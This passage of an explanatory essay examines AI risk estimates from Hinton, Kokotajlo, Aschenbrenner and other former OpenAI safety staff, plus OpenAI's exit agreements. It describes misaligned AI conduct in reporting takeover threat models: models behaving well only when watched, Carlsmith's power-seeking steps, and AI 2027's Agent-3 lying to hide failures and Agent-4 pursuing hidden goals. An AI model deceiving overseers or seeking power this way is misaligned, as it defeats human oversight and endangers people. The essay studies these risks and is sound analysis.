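Hinton usually describes the difficulty of alignment in words rather than numbers. At a conference in May 2023, he said that getting AI that is smarter than people to act for their benefit, in a world where some people want robot soldiers, "seems very hard to me", according to MIT Sloan. The same year he told Rothman, in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that the research question was how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control, and that "nobody knows the answer". He allowed in U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* that people might be able to keep smarter systems benevolent, "but maybe not", and complained that many more researchers work on improving AI than on keeping it under control.

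Hinton doubts that researchers can make AI safe by looking inside it. He asked Thompson to imagine a network that answers a yes-or-no question by weighing 600,000 faint patterns in favour of "yes" against 300,000 equally faint ones in favour of "no". The answer is clearly "yes", but a full explanation would have to go through all 600,000 patterns. A neuron deep inside a network is also hard to interpret because its effect depends on what other neurons are doing. Hinton once wrote a program that let him adjust a small network's weights with mouse buttons, and he found adjusting them by hand extremely difficult. He thinks developers could make a model empathetic by training it on examples of empathy, but not by editing its weights directly. If he is right, they would have to judge the result mostly from how the model behaves, and a model might behave well only because it was being watched.

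By 2025 he had begun to propose ways of living with AI that people cannot control. In July he called for international research institutes to study how to train benevolent AI and how to make sure the most powerful systems are benevolent. Those systems could then restrain the malevolent ones that bad actors train, "because we won't be able to". He hoped the United States and China could at least collaborate on making AI less likely to want to take over.

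In August he suggested giving AI a "maternal instinct", according to Fortune (2025). He could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, so he said "they will be the mothers, and we will be the babies". This gives researchers a goal but no method for reaching it. Evolution produced the bond between mother and child over millions of years, and developers would need to produce an equivalent through training and check that it was genuine.

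Hinton still supports efforts to contain AI in the meantime. In October 2026, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures.

### His figures, and the difference an average makes

Hinton's estimates have covered different events and time periods, and he has only sometimes made clear whether they reflect his own impression or take account of others' opinions.

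| When | Figure | Event | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, at Google | "Not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | None | None given |
| 2024, METR session | Above 50% | "The existential threat" | None | His own impression |
| 2024, METR session | 10–20% | The same | None | Allows for the opinions of people he knows |
| Late 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | None given |
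| 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems take over | None | "Just a wild guess" |
| July 2025 | About 20% | AI "devours all of us" | 20 years | "Gut feelings" |
| September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Human extinction | He was responding to a claim about the next ten years | Nobody knows how to estimate it |
| November 2026 | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates humanity | None | None given |

The "wild guess" comes from an interview quoted by TechSpot.

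Both 2024 figures come from a question session at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hinton said of the higher one, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less".

A small average shows how one person can honestly hold both numbers. Suppose a researcher's own impression is 60%, and four colleagues whom she respects equally say 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%. If she counts herself as one voice among five, her all-things-considered estimate is:

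(60 + 10 + 5 + 3 + 2) / 5 = 16%

The colleagues average 5%, so the same sum is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 5, or 16%. To get between 10 and 20%, she has to give her own impression a weight of about 9 to 27%, which is quite modest for somebody who knows the subject as well as Hinton does. The result also depends on how she combines the numbers, since the median of the five is only 5%. Hinton didn't explain how he combined his, so nobody can work back from his range to what his friends believe.

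An estimate adjusted for colleagues' views changes little when the researcher changes her own mind. If her own impression fell from 60% to 40%, her adjusted figure would drop only from 16% to 12%, and a listener might not notice. If her impression stayed the same but the two least worried colleagues both moved to 20%, the adjusted figure would rise from 16% to 23%. Hinton's estimate has stayed at roughly 10 to 20% since 2024, which is therefore weak evidence that his own impression hasn't changed.

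Adjusted estimates also distort averages that other people calculate from them. If a journalist asked all five people for a number and the researcher answered 16% instead of 60%, the average would be about 7%. The views of her four less worried colleagues would count twice, once in their own answers and again in hers.

Hinton had been gone from Google for more than a year when he explained why he kept his higher estimate to himself, so his job there can't explain it. Respect for colleagues who disagreed probably lowered his public estimate for longer than the job did.

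The apparently lower figure for September 2026 doesn't show that Hinton had become less worried since July 2025, because Semafor reports it without a time period. He was responding to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. If he was thinking of the same decade, his two statements agree closely, since a constant yearly risk that adds up to 20% over 20 years comes to about 10.6% over the first ten.

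In the same BBC interview, he called an estimate of 1% foolish, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report on the broadcast. He also said he used to think a catastrophe might come in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or even less. If his total estimate is about the same but he expects the danger so much sooner, he must think the next few years are riskier than he did in 2023.

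In November 2026 a reporter asked Hinton whether AI might exterminate mankind, and he answered that there was "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He gave no number. He said people could still do a lot to prevent it but were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with superintelligent AI.

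## 2024: the resignations from OpenAI's safety teams

Unlike Hinton, who spoke well of Google when he retired, the researchers who left OpenAI's safety teams in the first half of 2024 mostly criticised the company, and some said they no longer trusted it. William Saunders left in February, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner in April, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in May. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, and the other four resigned.

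Kokotajlo worked in OpenAI's governance division, where he forecast AI progress. The others belonged to the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control superintelligence. Sutskever, also the company's chief scientist, led the team with Leike. OpenAI dissolved it after they left.

### Kokotajlo's estimate before he joined

Kokotajlo gave risk estimates before, during and after his two years at OpenAI, so his case is a good test of whether leaving changed his view or only his audience. According to his own biography, he had dropped out of a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research group. He joined OpenAI in 2022.

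The year before, he reviewed a draft report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their developers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outdo the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He divided the route to catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

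Aschenbrenner reviewed the same draft, so two of the five people who left in 2024 had answered the same questions before either worked at OpenAI. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists the reviewers' estimates side by side.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 25% | 77% |
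| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do very great damage, such as $1 trillion | 65% | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 20% | 95% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% |
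| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.5% | 44% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.5% | 65% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is well above the product of his six figures because he thought multiplying the probabilities of many steps understates a risk. People tend to put every step somewhat below certainty, and even six steps at 90% each multiply to only 53%. He also seems to have given some weight to people more pessimistic than he was, so the 65% may not be purely his own impression. In the ten reviews that Carlsmith first published, only Nate Soares of MIRI gave a higher figure.

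This was a very high estimate from someone who had not yet worked at a frontier lab. He also expected powerful AI soon, with a median date of 2030. He had moved his forecast from 2050 to 2030 by the end of 2021, before he joined OpenAI. A June 2024 New York Times article, carried by the NZ Herald, reports that he predicted AGI for 2050 in an earlier job and shortened his forecast after he saw how fast AI was improving. Readers could wrongly infer that he saw this at OpenAI.

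### What he said while at OpenAI

In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, Kokotajlo put his p(doom) at "something like 80%". He was working mostly on evaluations that test whether a model has dangerous abilities. He was tentatively optimistic about the plan behind them, which was for society to delay building the most dangerous systems until researchers had done more work on alignment and security. Without that optimism, his estimate would presumably have been higher.

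One user replied that their own p(doom) was at most 10%, partly because they thought alignment was solvable. Kokotajlo agreed that it was, and that researchers had made substantial progress on the core problems. The two disagreed about what would happen if powerful AI arrived before the work was finished. The other user thought humanity would still have a good chance of surviving, since alignment might turn out to be easy and aligned systems might then outnumber misaligned ones. Kokotajlo put the chance of getting lucky in this way at about 10%, and calculated that the other user must be putting it at about 80%. He thought events would move too fast for companies to take even fairly basic precautions, and that competition was already stopping them from taking some even more basic ones.

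He gave one of the highest risk estimates of any lab employee, though he was fairly hopeful about alignment as a technical problem. His estimate was high because he expected researchers to have so little time to work on it.

He said he hadn't been preaching his views inside the company but hadn't been hiding them either. When someone asked how they compared with his colleagues' views, he said he wouldn't want to speak for other people without getting approval first. He was cautious about describing what his colleagues and managers believed, but he publicly put the chance of doom at 80% under his own name.

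### Why he left

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Sam Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", spending more on guarding against risks and less on racing to improve its models. According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo thought that safeguards such as OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft, which was meant to review new models before release, rarely slowed anything down. When he resigned in April 2024, he wrote to his team that "the world isn't ready, and we aren't ready", and that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human level.

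In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reports more of the researcher's reasons for leaving. He had begun to think about leaving before November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. Three board members who cared about AGI safety lost their seats, which he said "sort of sealed the deal". He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments were gaining more say over what was suitable. OpenAI did not respond when Goldman asked for comment on this.

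In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo called this "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, companies would measure the long-term risks of AGI and promise to act if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators would then use the results as a template. A similar plan had given him some hope in 2023.

He already believed AI was very dangerous when he joined OpenAI, so that belief can't explain why he left. His opinion of the company had changed. Selection still played a part in one respect, since someone who put the risk at 1% would probably have been less upset by the same behaviour. But he stayed for two years while thinking that what the company was building had a good chance of ending in disaster, and he told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference there.

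Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and was prepared to lose his shares over it. TIME noted in September 2024 that he still had to keep the company's secrets. He could therefore give his opinion of the risk, but couldn't always support it with what he had seen at OpenAI.

### The 70% since 2024

Two months after he resigned, Kokotajlo told The New York Times that there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He has given the same estimate ever since.

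| When | Position | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Before OpenAI | 65% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| 2023 | At OpenAI | About 80% | "Doom", not defined |
| June 2024 | Two months after leaving | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity |
| March 2026 | AI Futures Project | 70% | All humans dead, or something similarly bad |
| July 2026 | AI Futures Project | 70% | A very large catastrophe in which AI takes control |

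Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, after leaving OpenAI. His 70% estimate comes from an interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. According to Hamamoto's *Don't misread what the 70% means* (2026), many people took it as the chance of human extinction, although Kokotajlo corrected himself during the interview to say that extinction was only one possibility.

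Taken literally, the two statements from 2026 imply that almost every AI takeover would be about as bad as everyone dying. His 2021 review suggests that he believes this. In it, he gave a 98% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, compared with Aschenbrenner's 50%. Christiano expected that most people would survive in half of all takeovers, but he considered the future ruined in those cases too.

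The podcast's producers titled the episode "OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks", but he had given the same number to a newspaper two years earlier and a higher one while he was an employee. His estimate fell by about ten points after he left, which suggests he had not been concealing a more frightening one. By his own reasoning, losing confidence in OpenAI should have raised his estimate, but the fall probably means little because he was giving round numbers in answer to loosely worded questions.

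### *AI 2027* and what the figure depends on

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the next few years. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, played a summary of the plot at the start of a podcast interview with him. In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to do AI research, so each system helps build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. By March 2027 OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Agent-3 sometimes lies to cover up its failures. The safety team sees fewer lies over time but can't tell whether the system is becoming more honest or harder to catch.

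Agent-3 then creates Agent-4, which does a year's research in a week. Agent-4 has its own goals and plans to build a successor that shares them. OpenBrain's alignment team finds evidence of this, though not proof, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A ten-person committee must decide whether to suspend Agent-4 or keep using it.

AI 2027 has two endings. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the first draft by repeatedly adding whatever seemed most plausible next, and it ended with the fictional company OpenBrain racing ahead and AI taking over by 2030. For the second ending, they assumed that things turned out acceptably and looked for the smallest change to the story that might allow it. In that version, OpenBrain gives up a few months of its lead to work on safety, and the work succeeds. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this ending shows "humanity getting quite lucky" and that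 nobody should take it as a recommendation.

The story explains how a takeover might happen, but it adds no independent support to the 70%, because both come from Kokotajlo's judgment. His forecasting record does give the estimate some credibility. In 2021 he predicted the rise of chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and American export controls on AI chips. But these predictions were about what AI could do and how governments would react to it, and none of them tested whether a misaligned system would try to take over or whether anyone could stop it.

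His risk estimate also depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a contributor recalls him saying on a podcast that he was much less worried if it arrived after 2030. His own forecasts have moved in that direction. In June 2024 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. His median moved to 2028 while he was writing the scenario, and then to 2029. Much of the change came from a revised model. Another reason was a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI help but believed it had sped them up. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presented his rethinking as good news. By July 2026 his median for superintelligence was 2029, possibly 2028.

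A delay of a year or two should have lowered his p(doom) slightly, unless something else made him more pessimistic. He may round to the nearest ten, or 2029 may still feel too early to him because it is before the date after which he would worry much less.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a course of action. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040 and let outside scientists see enough of the work to catch up. Kokotajlo said in the podcast interview that he doesn't expect this to happen. His 70% estimate is therefore partly a prediction about what governments will do, and his time at OpenAI gave him no special insight into that.

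Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that most people inside the labs don't consider alignment difficult and expect to solve any problems as they go along. A smaller but significant group thinks it will be difficult and wants its company to win the race so that it can use part of its lead to work on safety. This is his impression from conversations, and he said that opinions inside the companies vary a lot. If it is accurate, his 80% estimate in 2023 made him an outlier at OpenAI and did not reflect what most of the staff privately believed.

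Kokotajlo also worries about who would control an aligned superintelligence. A few companies, each running a million copies of its best model, could make almost every important decision without anyone else's cooperation. Better alignment would not prevent this and might make it easier. His 70% estimate is for AI taking control, so it excludes this danger.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's 2021 risk estimate of 0.5% was less than a hundredth of Kokotajlo's 65%. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) wrote that he expected people to correct a misaligned system long before it could take over. Such a system would appear in a world full of other AI systems and rival powers. He saw China and Amazon as powerful agents with bad or imperfect aims that others keep in check. A dangerous system would also need a lot of computing power, and a government could intercept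 chip shipments or bomb the data centres. He thought societies were generally far too cautious about new technology, citing the authorities' suspension of a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

He also doubted that a takeover would be so bad. He reasoned that if people let an AI take over, it would probably be only slightly misaligned. For example, it might maximise economic output and neglect opera. He even thought it plausible that AI would have better values than humans.

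Carlsmith replied to him point by point in the same document. Humans compete with and restrain one another, but chimpanzees are still powerless. Rival AI systems could likewise restrain each other while people lost control of the future. If nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one, so adding more of them doesn't help. Training a system also takes much more computing power than running it.

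Carlsmith's reply about rival systems is strong, because Aschenbrenner's argument works only if people can trust some of the AI systems on their side, and whether they can is the central question of the alignment problem. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that he would be much more worried if AI ability jumped extremely suddenly ("foom"), or if many systems might deceive people in the same way for years. He said that research into how likely these were could change his estimate substantially.

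Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team. Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked with him there, says in a blog post titled *Situational Awareness* that he left in "disputed circumstances". OpenAI accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that the company was also unhappy about a memo he had sent to the board on its poor security.

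In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. In 2021 he had given only a 25% chance that systems able to plan and seek power would be possible by 2070. He wrote that AGI might then automate AI research and compress many years of progress into a year or less. He considered alignment a solvable problem, but warned that things could easily go wrong during such a rapid transition.

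Earlier dates can't account for the whole change. Raising the first of his 2021 figures from 25% to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives a product of only 2%, which seems too low to fit the alarm in his essays. He must also have become less confident that people would correct a misaligned system in time. That makes sense, because he had come to expect something close to the sudden jump he had named in 2021 as a reason to worry.

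Aschenbrenner is the clearest example in this group of someone who changed his mind, and his earlier view is recorded in writing. He probably changed it before he left, since someone who still put the risk at 0.5% would have had little reason to join a team devoted to it.

### Jan Leike

In 2023, while leading the superalignment team, Leike gave his p(doom) as between 10% and 90%. Amodei's 25%, Christiano's 46% and Kokotajlo's 80% all fall within this range. The range is too wide to reveal even a large change in Leike's view over the following year. He was, however, willing to say publicly, while a senior employee, that a catastrophe might be more likely than not.

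In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then and giving it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned ten months later. He wrote in a series of posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time.

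These complaints were about effort and resources, and he didn't announce a higher risk estimate with them. He had the right experience to make them because he knew what the company had promised his team and what it had delivered.

Within weeks of resigning, Jan Leike was leading similar work at Anthropic, where he has since written that alignment is not solved but increasingly looks solvable. He has become more hopeful in public since leaving OpenAI, contrary to what people usually expect of someone who resigns over safety. His optimism may partly reflect his new job, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if it can solve alignment while it builds frontier models. But he has also kept working on the problem directly, and his hope is compatible with his complaint that OpenAI gave safety research too little computing power, since withholding those resources wastes a good chance to solve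 alignment if research can solve it.

### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had more influence there than any of the others but said the least about why he left. In his statement, which Fortune (2024) quoted, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". He said he was confident that it would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally.

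Sutskever's earlier behaviour suggests that he was more worried than this. As a board member, he had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, a decision the directors attributed to Altman's lack of candour. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), published less than three months before Sutskever left, repeated a New York Times report that he had become afraid AI could wipe out humanity. After the dismissal failed, he almost vanished from public view, and people on social media began to ask, "What did Ilya see?"

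No one outside OpenAI has found evidence that Ilya Sutskever saw anything specific there. His polite farewell is poor evidence of what he believed, since departing executives usually praise the company, and he had just lost a bitter fight with its chief executive. An exit agreement might explain some of his reserve, but OpenAI said the month he left that it would release former staff from their promises not to criticise it, and he has had years to speak since then.

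In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In a podcast interview in November 2025, he guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. He suggested that developers should aim for AI that cares about all sentient life. He had also become more sympathetic to releasing powerful AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine such systems until they see them. He evidently thinks that alignment is a serious problem and that a small company has a chance of solving it. But he has never given a well-known probability of failure, so it is unclear whether his estimate rose or fell.

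### William Saunders

Saunders was a research engineer at OpenAI for about three years and worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He said in the summer of 2024 that he had often asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. NASA had tried to predict what could go wrong on the way to the moon and built in ways to recover. The Titanic's owners had trusted the ship's safety features and hadn't provided enough lifeboats. He decided that OpenAI was more like the Titanic and didn't want to keep working there.

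The comparison is about preparation and doesn't include a probability. A ship with too few lifeboats is badly prepared whether its chance of sinking is 1% or 50%. Saunders made the same complaint to The New York Times, objecting to OpenAI's attitude of releasing products to "see what happens and fix them afterward".

In August Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote a letter supporting SB 1047. They had resigned from OpenAI, according to a passage quoted by The Decoder, because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop" its AI systems. In September Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might be as little as three years away, that nobody knew how to make sure it would be safe and under control, and that he doubted OpenAI would be ready in time.

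His statement about control is his strongest technical claim, and he had worked on a method that might have helped. It doesn't establish how hard the problem is, because researchers may not yet know how to do something that they could work out in a few years. He doesn't seem to have published a p(doom) while at the company that could be compared with his later warnings.

### What they agreed on, and OpenAI's reply

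The five researchers disagreed more about alignment than news coverage of their departures suggested. Leike thinks it increasingly looks solvable. Aschenbrenner also called it solvable, but feared that people would have to solve it in a hurry. Kokotajlo agreed in 2023 that it was solvable but still gave an 80% chance of doom. Saunders told senators that nobody knew how to do it. Sutskever has started a company whose success depends on solving it.

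Apart from Sutskever, the departing researchers agreed that OpenAI wasn't preparing well enough. Leike thought it was neglecting safety for products, Aschenbrenner thought its security was too weak, and Kokotajlo and Saunders didn't trust it to behave responsibly. They could agree on this without agreeing on a risk estimate, because a company may be unprepared for a danger of any size. Their agreement is also stronger evidence than a shared p(doom) would be, since they had all seen how the company worked. But they weren't independent observers, because they knew one another, most had worked on the same team, and Leike's exit encouraged others to speak out.

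OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of having built more capable and safer systems than anyone else, and that it trusted its scientific approach to risk. It agreed that debate about the technology was crucial. A spokesperson said employees could raise concerns through several channels, including an anonymous hotline. In May 2024 the company set up a committee to advise on safety decisions across its projects, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. Some of the remaining superalignment researchers moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

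This reply was mostly about the products OpenAI was already selling, where its record was fairly good. The former employees were worried about systems that didn't exist yet, and a good record with chatbots is weak evidence that a company could control something smarter than its own staff. A new committee might have helped, but no one could tell from its creation whether it would ever delay a release. Kokotajlo had made the same objection to the earlier review board.

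Other critics, including the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought that people in AI safety exaggerated the threat to humanity and that AGI was still decades away. If they were right, OpenAI had plenty of time to prepare, and the quarrel over its priorities mattered much less.

Kokotajlo thought people still at OpenAI risked groupthink. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most people there believe and on their incentives, so it was no surprise that each company thought humanity would benefit if it won the race. His own position isn't neutral either, because he now runs an organisation that became famous for predicting an AI takeover and works among people who share his fears. His 2021 review is valuable because he wrote down his 65% estimate before he worked for OpenAI or became known as its critic.

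## 2024: the contracts that kept former staff silent

Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI openly because he had refused to sign its exit agreement. Most people who left before him had probably signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, reports that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign since at least 2017 and suggests that more than 500 people might have done so. The public learned of the practice only in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described the documents in Vox.

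### How the exit agreement worked

Employees didn't sign the agreement when they joined. OpenAI gave it to them as they left, as part of a general release, a contract in which someone gives up legal claims against a former employer. It worked like this:

1. The employee promised never to criticise OpenAI. The ban lasted for life and covered disparaging statements about the company to any third party.
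2. The employee promised to keep the terms secret. Piper wrote, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, that even admitting the agreement existed would break it.
3. If the employee refused to sign, or signed and later broke a promise, OpenAI could cancel all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.
4. An employee who broke the agreement also became liable for any damages OpenAI suffered, with no upper limit.

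People who resign normally keep their vested equity and give up only their unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026. The threat to equity didn't apply to the first people to leave OpenAI, because it was then purely a nonprofit and had no shares to give them.

People disagreed about how much the agreement restricted former staff. The LessWrong post suggested that a clause against interfering with OpenAI's investors and suppliers might forbid anything that lowered the company's value, including support for regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing business relationships, and the authors conceded that he might be right. A former employee who went on to work at METR had legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

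An unenforceable contract can still silence people if challenging it means risking their savings. One former employee quoted by Fortune (2024) had signed only to avoid a loss. The METR employee, however, was fairly sure it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take their shares, and had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed.

The secrecy clause also misled the public. Suppose 100 people leave a lab and 40 of them have serious criticisms of it. If everyone is free to speak, perhaps 20 of the critics do, so 20 of the 80 people who stay quiet, or 25%, are critics. Under a strict agreement, perhaps only 2 critics speak, so 38 of the 98 people who stay quiet, or 39%, are critics. That is almost the same as the 40% in the whole group, so an outsider learns almost nothing from a person's silence. But an outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will still take the silence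 as a sign that the person was content.

As a way around this, the LessWrong post suggested that former staff who were free to speak say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others conspicuous. The idea came from companies that state on their websites that they have never received a secret government order for customers' data, and remove the statement if they receive one.

### What OpenAI withdrew

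*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign. That was about 85% of his family's net worth.

After Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling vested equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him calling this "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai" and saying he hadn't known about it. Piper then published documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read them closely, but they make his claim of ignorance harder to believe.

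OpenAI promised never to cancel vested equity and began writing to former employees to release them from the ban on criticizing the company. Kokotajlo had risked his shares, but the company reversed its policy before he had to forfeit them.

When the LessWrong post appeared, only five people had publicly reported their release. One reason was that some of OpenAI's emails lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. A person who had worked there in 2017 wanted to announce their release, but noticed that they still weren't allowed to admit there had been an agreement. They wrote back to ask for permission, and the company gave it. OpenAI told some other former employees by email that it didn't intend to enforce the agreement at all, but it released the METR employee from only parts of it, including the ban on criticism. The METR employee also pointed out that the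 original contract allowed changes only through a document signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

OpenAI seems to have sent the release emails to nearly everyone who had signed since 2019. The main exceptions were people with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. Sutskever had one of these, and Anthropic's founders probably did too. The general release therefore didn't cover Sutskever, which makes his reserve since 2024 even weaker evidence that he had no complaints.

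### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees criticised the industry's practices in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven had left OpenAI and four still worked there. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who was still at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only person working at a frontier lab who signed by name. Kokotajlo and Saunders were among the former OpenAI employees who signed by name. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

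The signatories listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction". They gave no probability and said they were hopeful that people could reduce the risks adequately. Someone who put extinction at 1% could have signed the letter as readily as Kokotajlo did at 70%. The letter is good evidence that four people inside OpenAI were afraid to complain under their own names, but readers can learn very little from it about how likely those four thought a catastrophe was.

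Non-disparagement was only part of their complaint. They said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, which might be the ones failing to act. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked the companies to:

- stop using or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening vested equity over it;
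- set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the first demand two weeks earlier. The last demand was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. But the signatories agreed that staff should use a proper anonymous process first if one existed. OpenAI's anonymous hotline didn't meet this standard by itself, because the signatories wanted a way to reach people the company didn't employ.

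Years earlier, Christiano had proposed another way for staff to correct their employer without leaking anything. A lab would mark certain public statements, and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which readers would see next to the statements. The METR employee thought this would suit promises to pause development when a model becomes too dangerous. It would give the public some of what insiders know without anyone having to resign, though a lab could avoid embarrassment by marking very few statements.

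### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, but in a milder form. In the summer of 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. Nanda said his own agreement with Anthropic had forbidden him to reveal that it existed, and that the company had since released him.

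Departing Anthropic staff were under less pressure to sign than those at OpenAI, because a person who turns down a severance agreement loses the extra money on offer but keeps the shares they have earned. As at OpenAI, the secrecy meant that outsiders couldn't tell which former employees were free to criticise the company.

Google DeepMind's best-known restrictions limit where people can work next. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that the company held some staff in Britain to non-compete periods of up to a year, often on full pay. A non-compete bars people from joining a rival, but not from discussing the risks of AI. However, Hinton held back because he was still taking Google's money, and a researcher on paid leave who feels the same way may wait up to an extra year before speaking.

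### Christiano's agreement

OpenAI appointed Christiano to its nonprofit's board in September 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). Readers of his announcement asked whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. He said that he had signed the standard one and had never addressed the matter publicly.

He also said that he held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, and that he held none in 2026. He disagreed with the legal and practical analysis in a summary of the agreement that one reader had cited.

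In 2024, the LessWrong post had named him among officials and safety evaluators who might be under the agreement, and had invited anyone who wasn't to say so. By then he was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, so a secret promise not to criticise a leading AI company would be a matter of public interest. One commenter replied that people in such jobs avoid attacking individual companies anyway, because they need to look impartial. Another answered that officials may sometimes have to speak out, and that the public should know if they have a personal reason not to.

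Both points are fair. Christiano's statement about equity removes the most obvious financial motive for the years after he joined the government, but it leaves open whether he still had shares to lose when he published his risk estimates in April 2023. Since OpenAI had released nearly everyone who left when he did, he could probably have disclosed the agreement two years before anyone asked. One of the readers who had raised the problem called Christiano's long reply reasonable.

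### What the law protects

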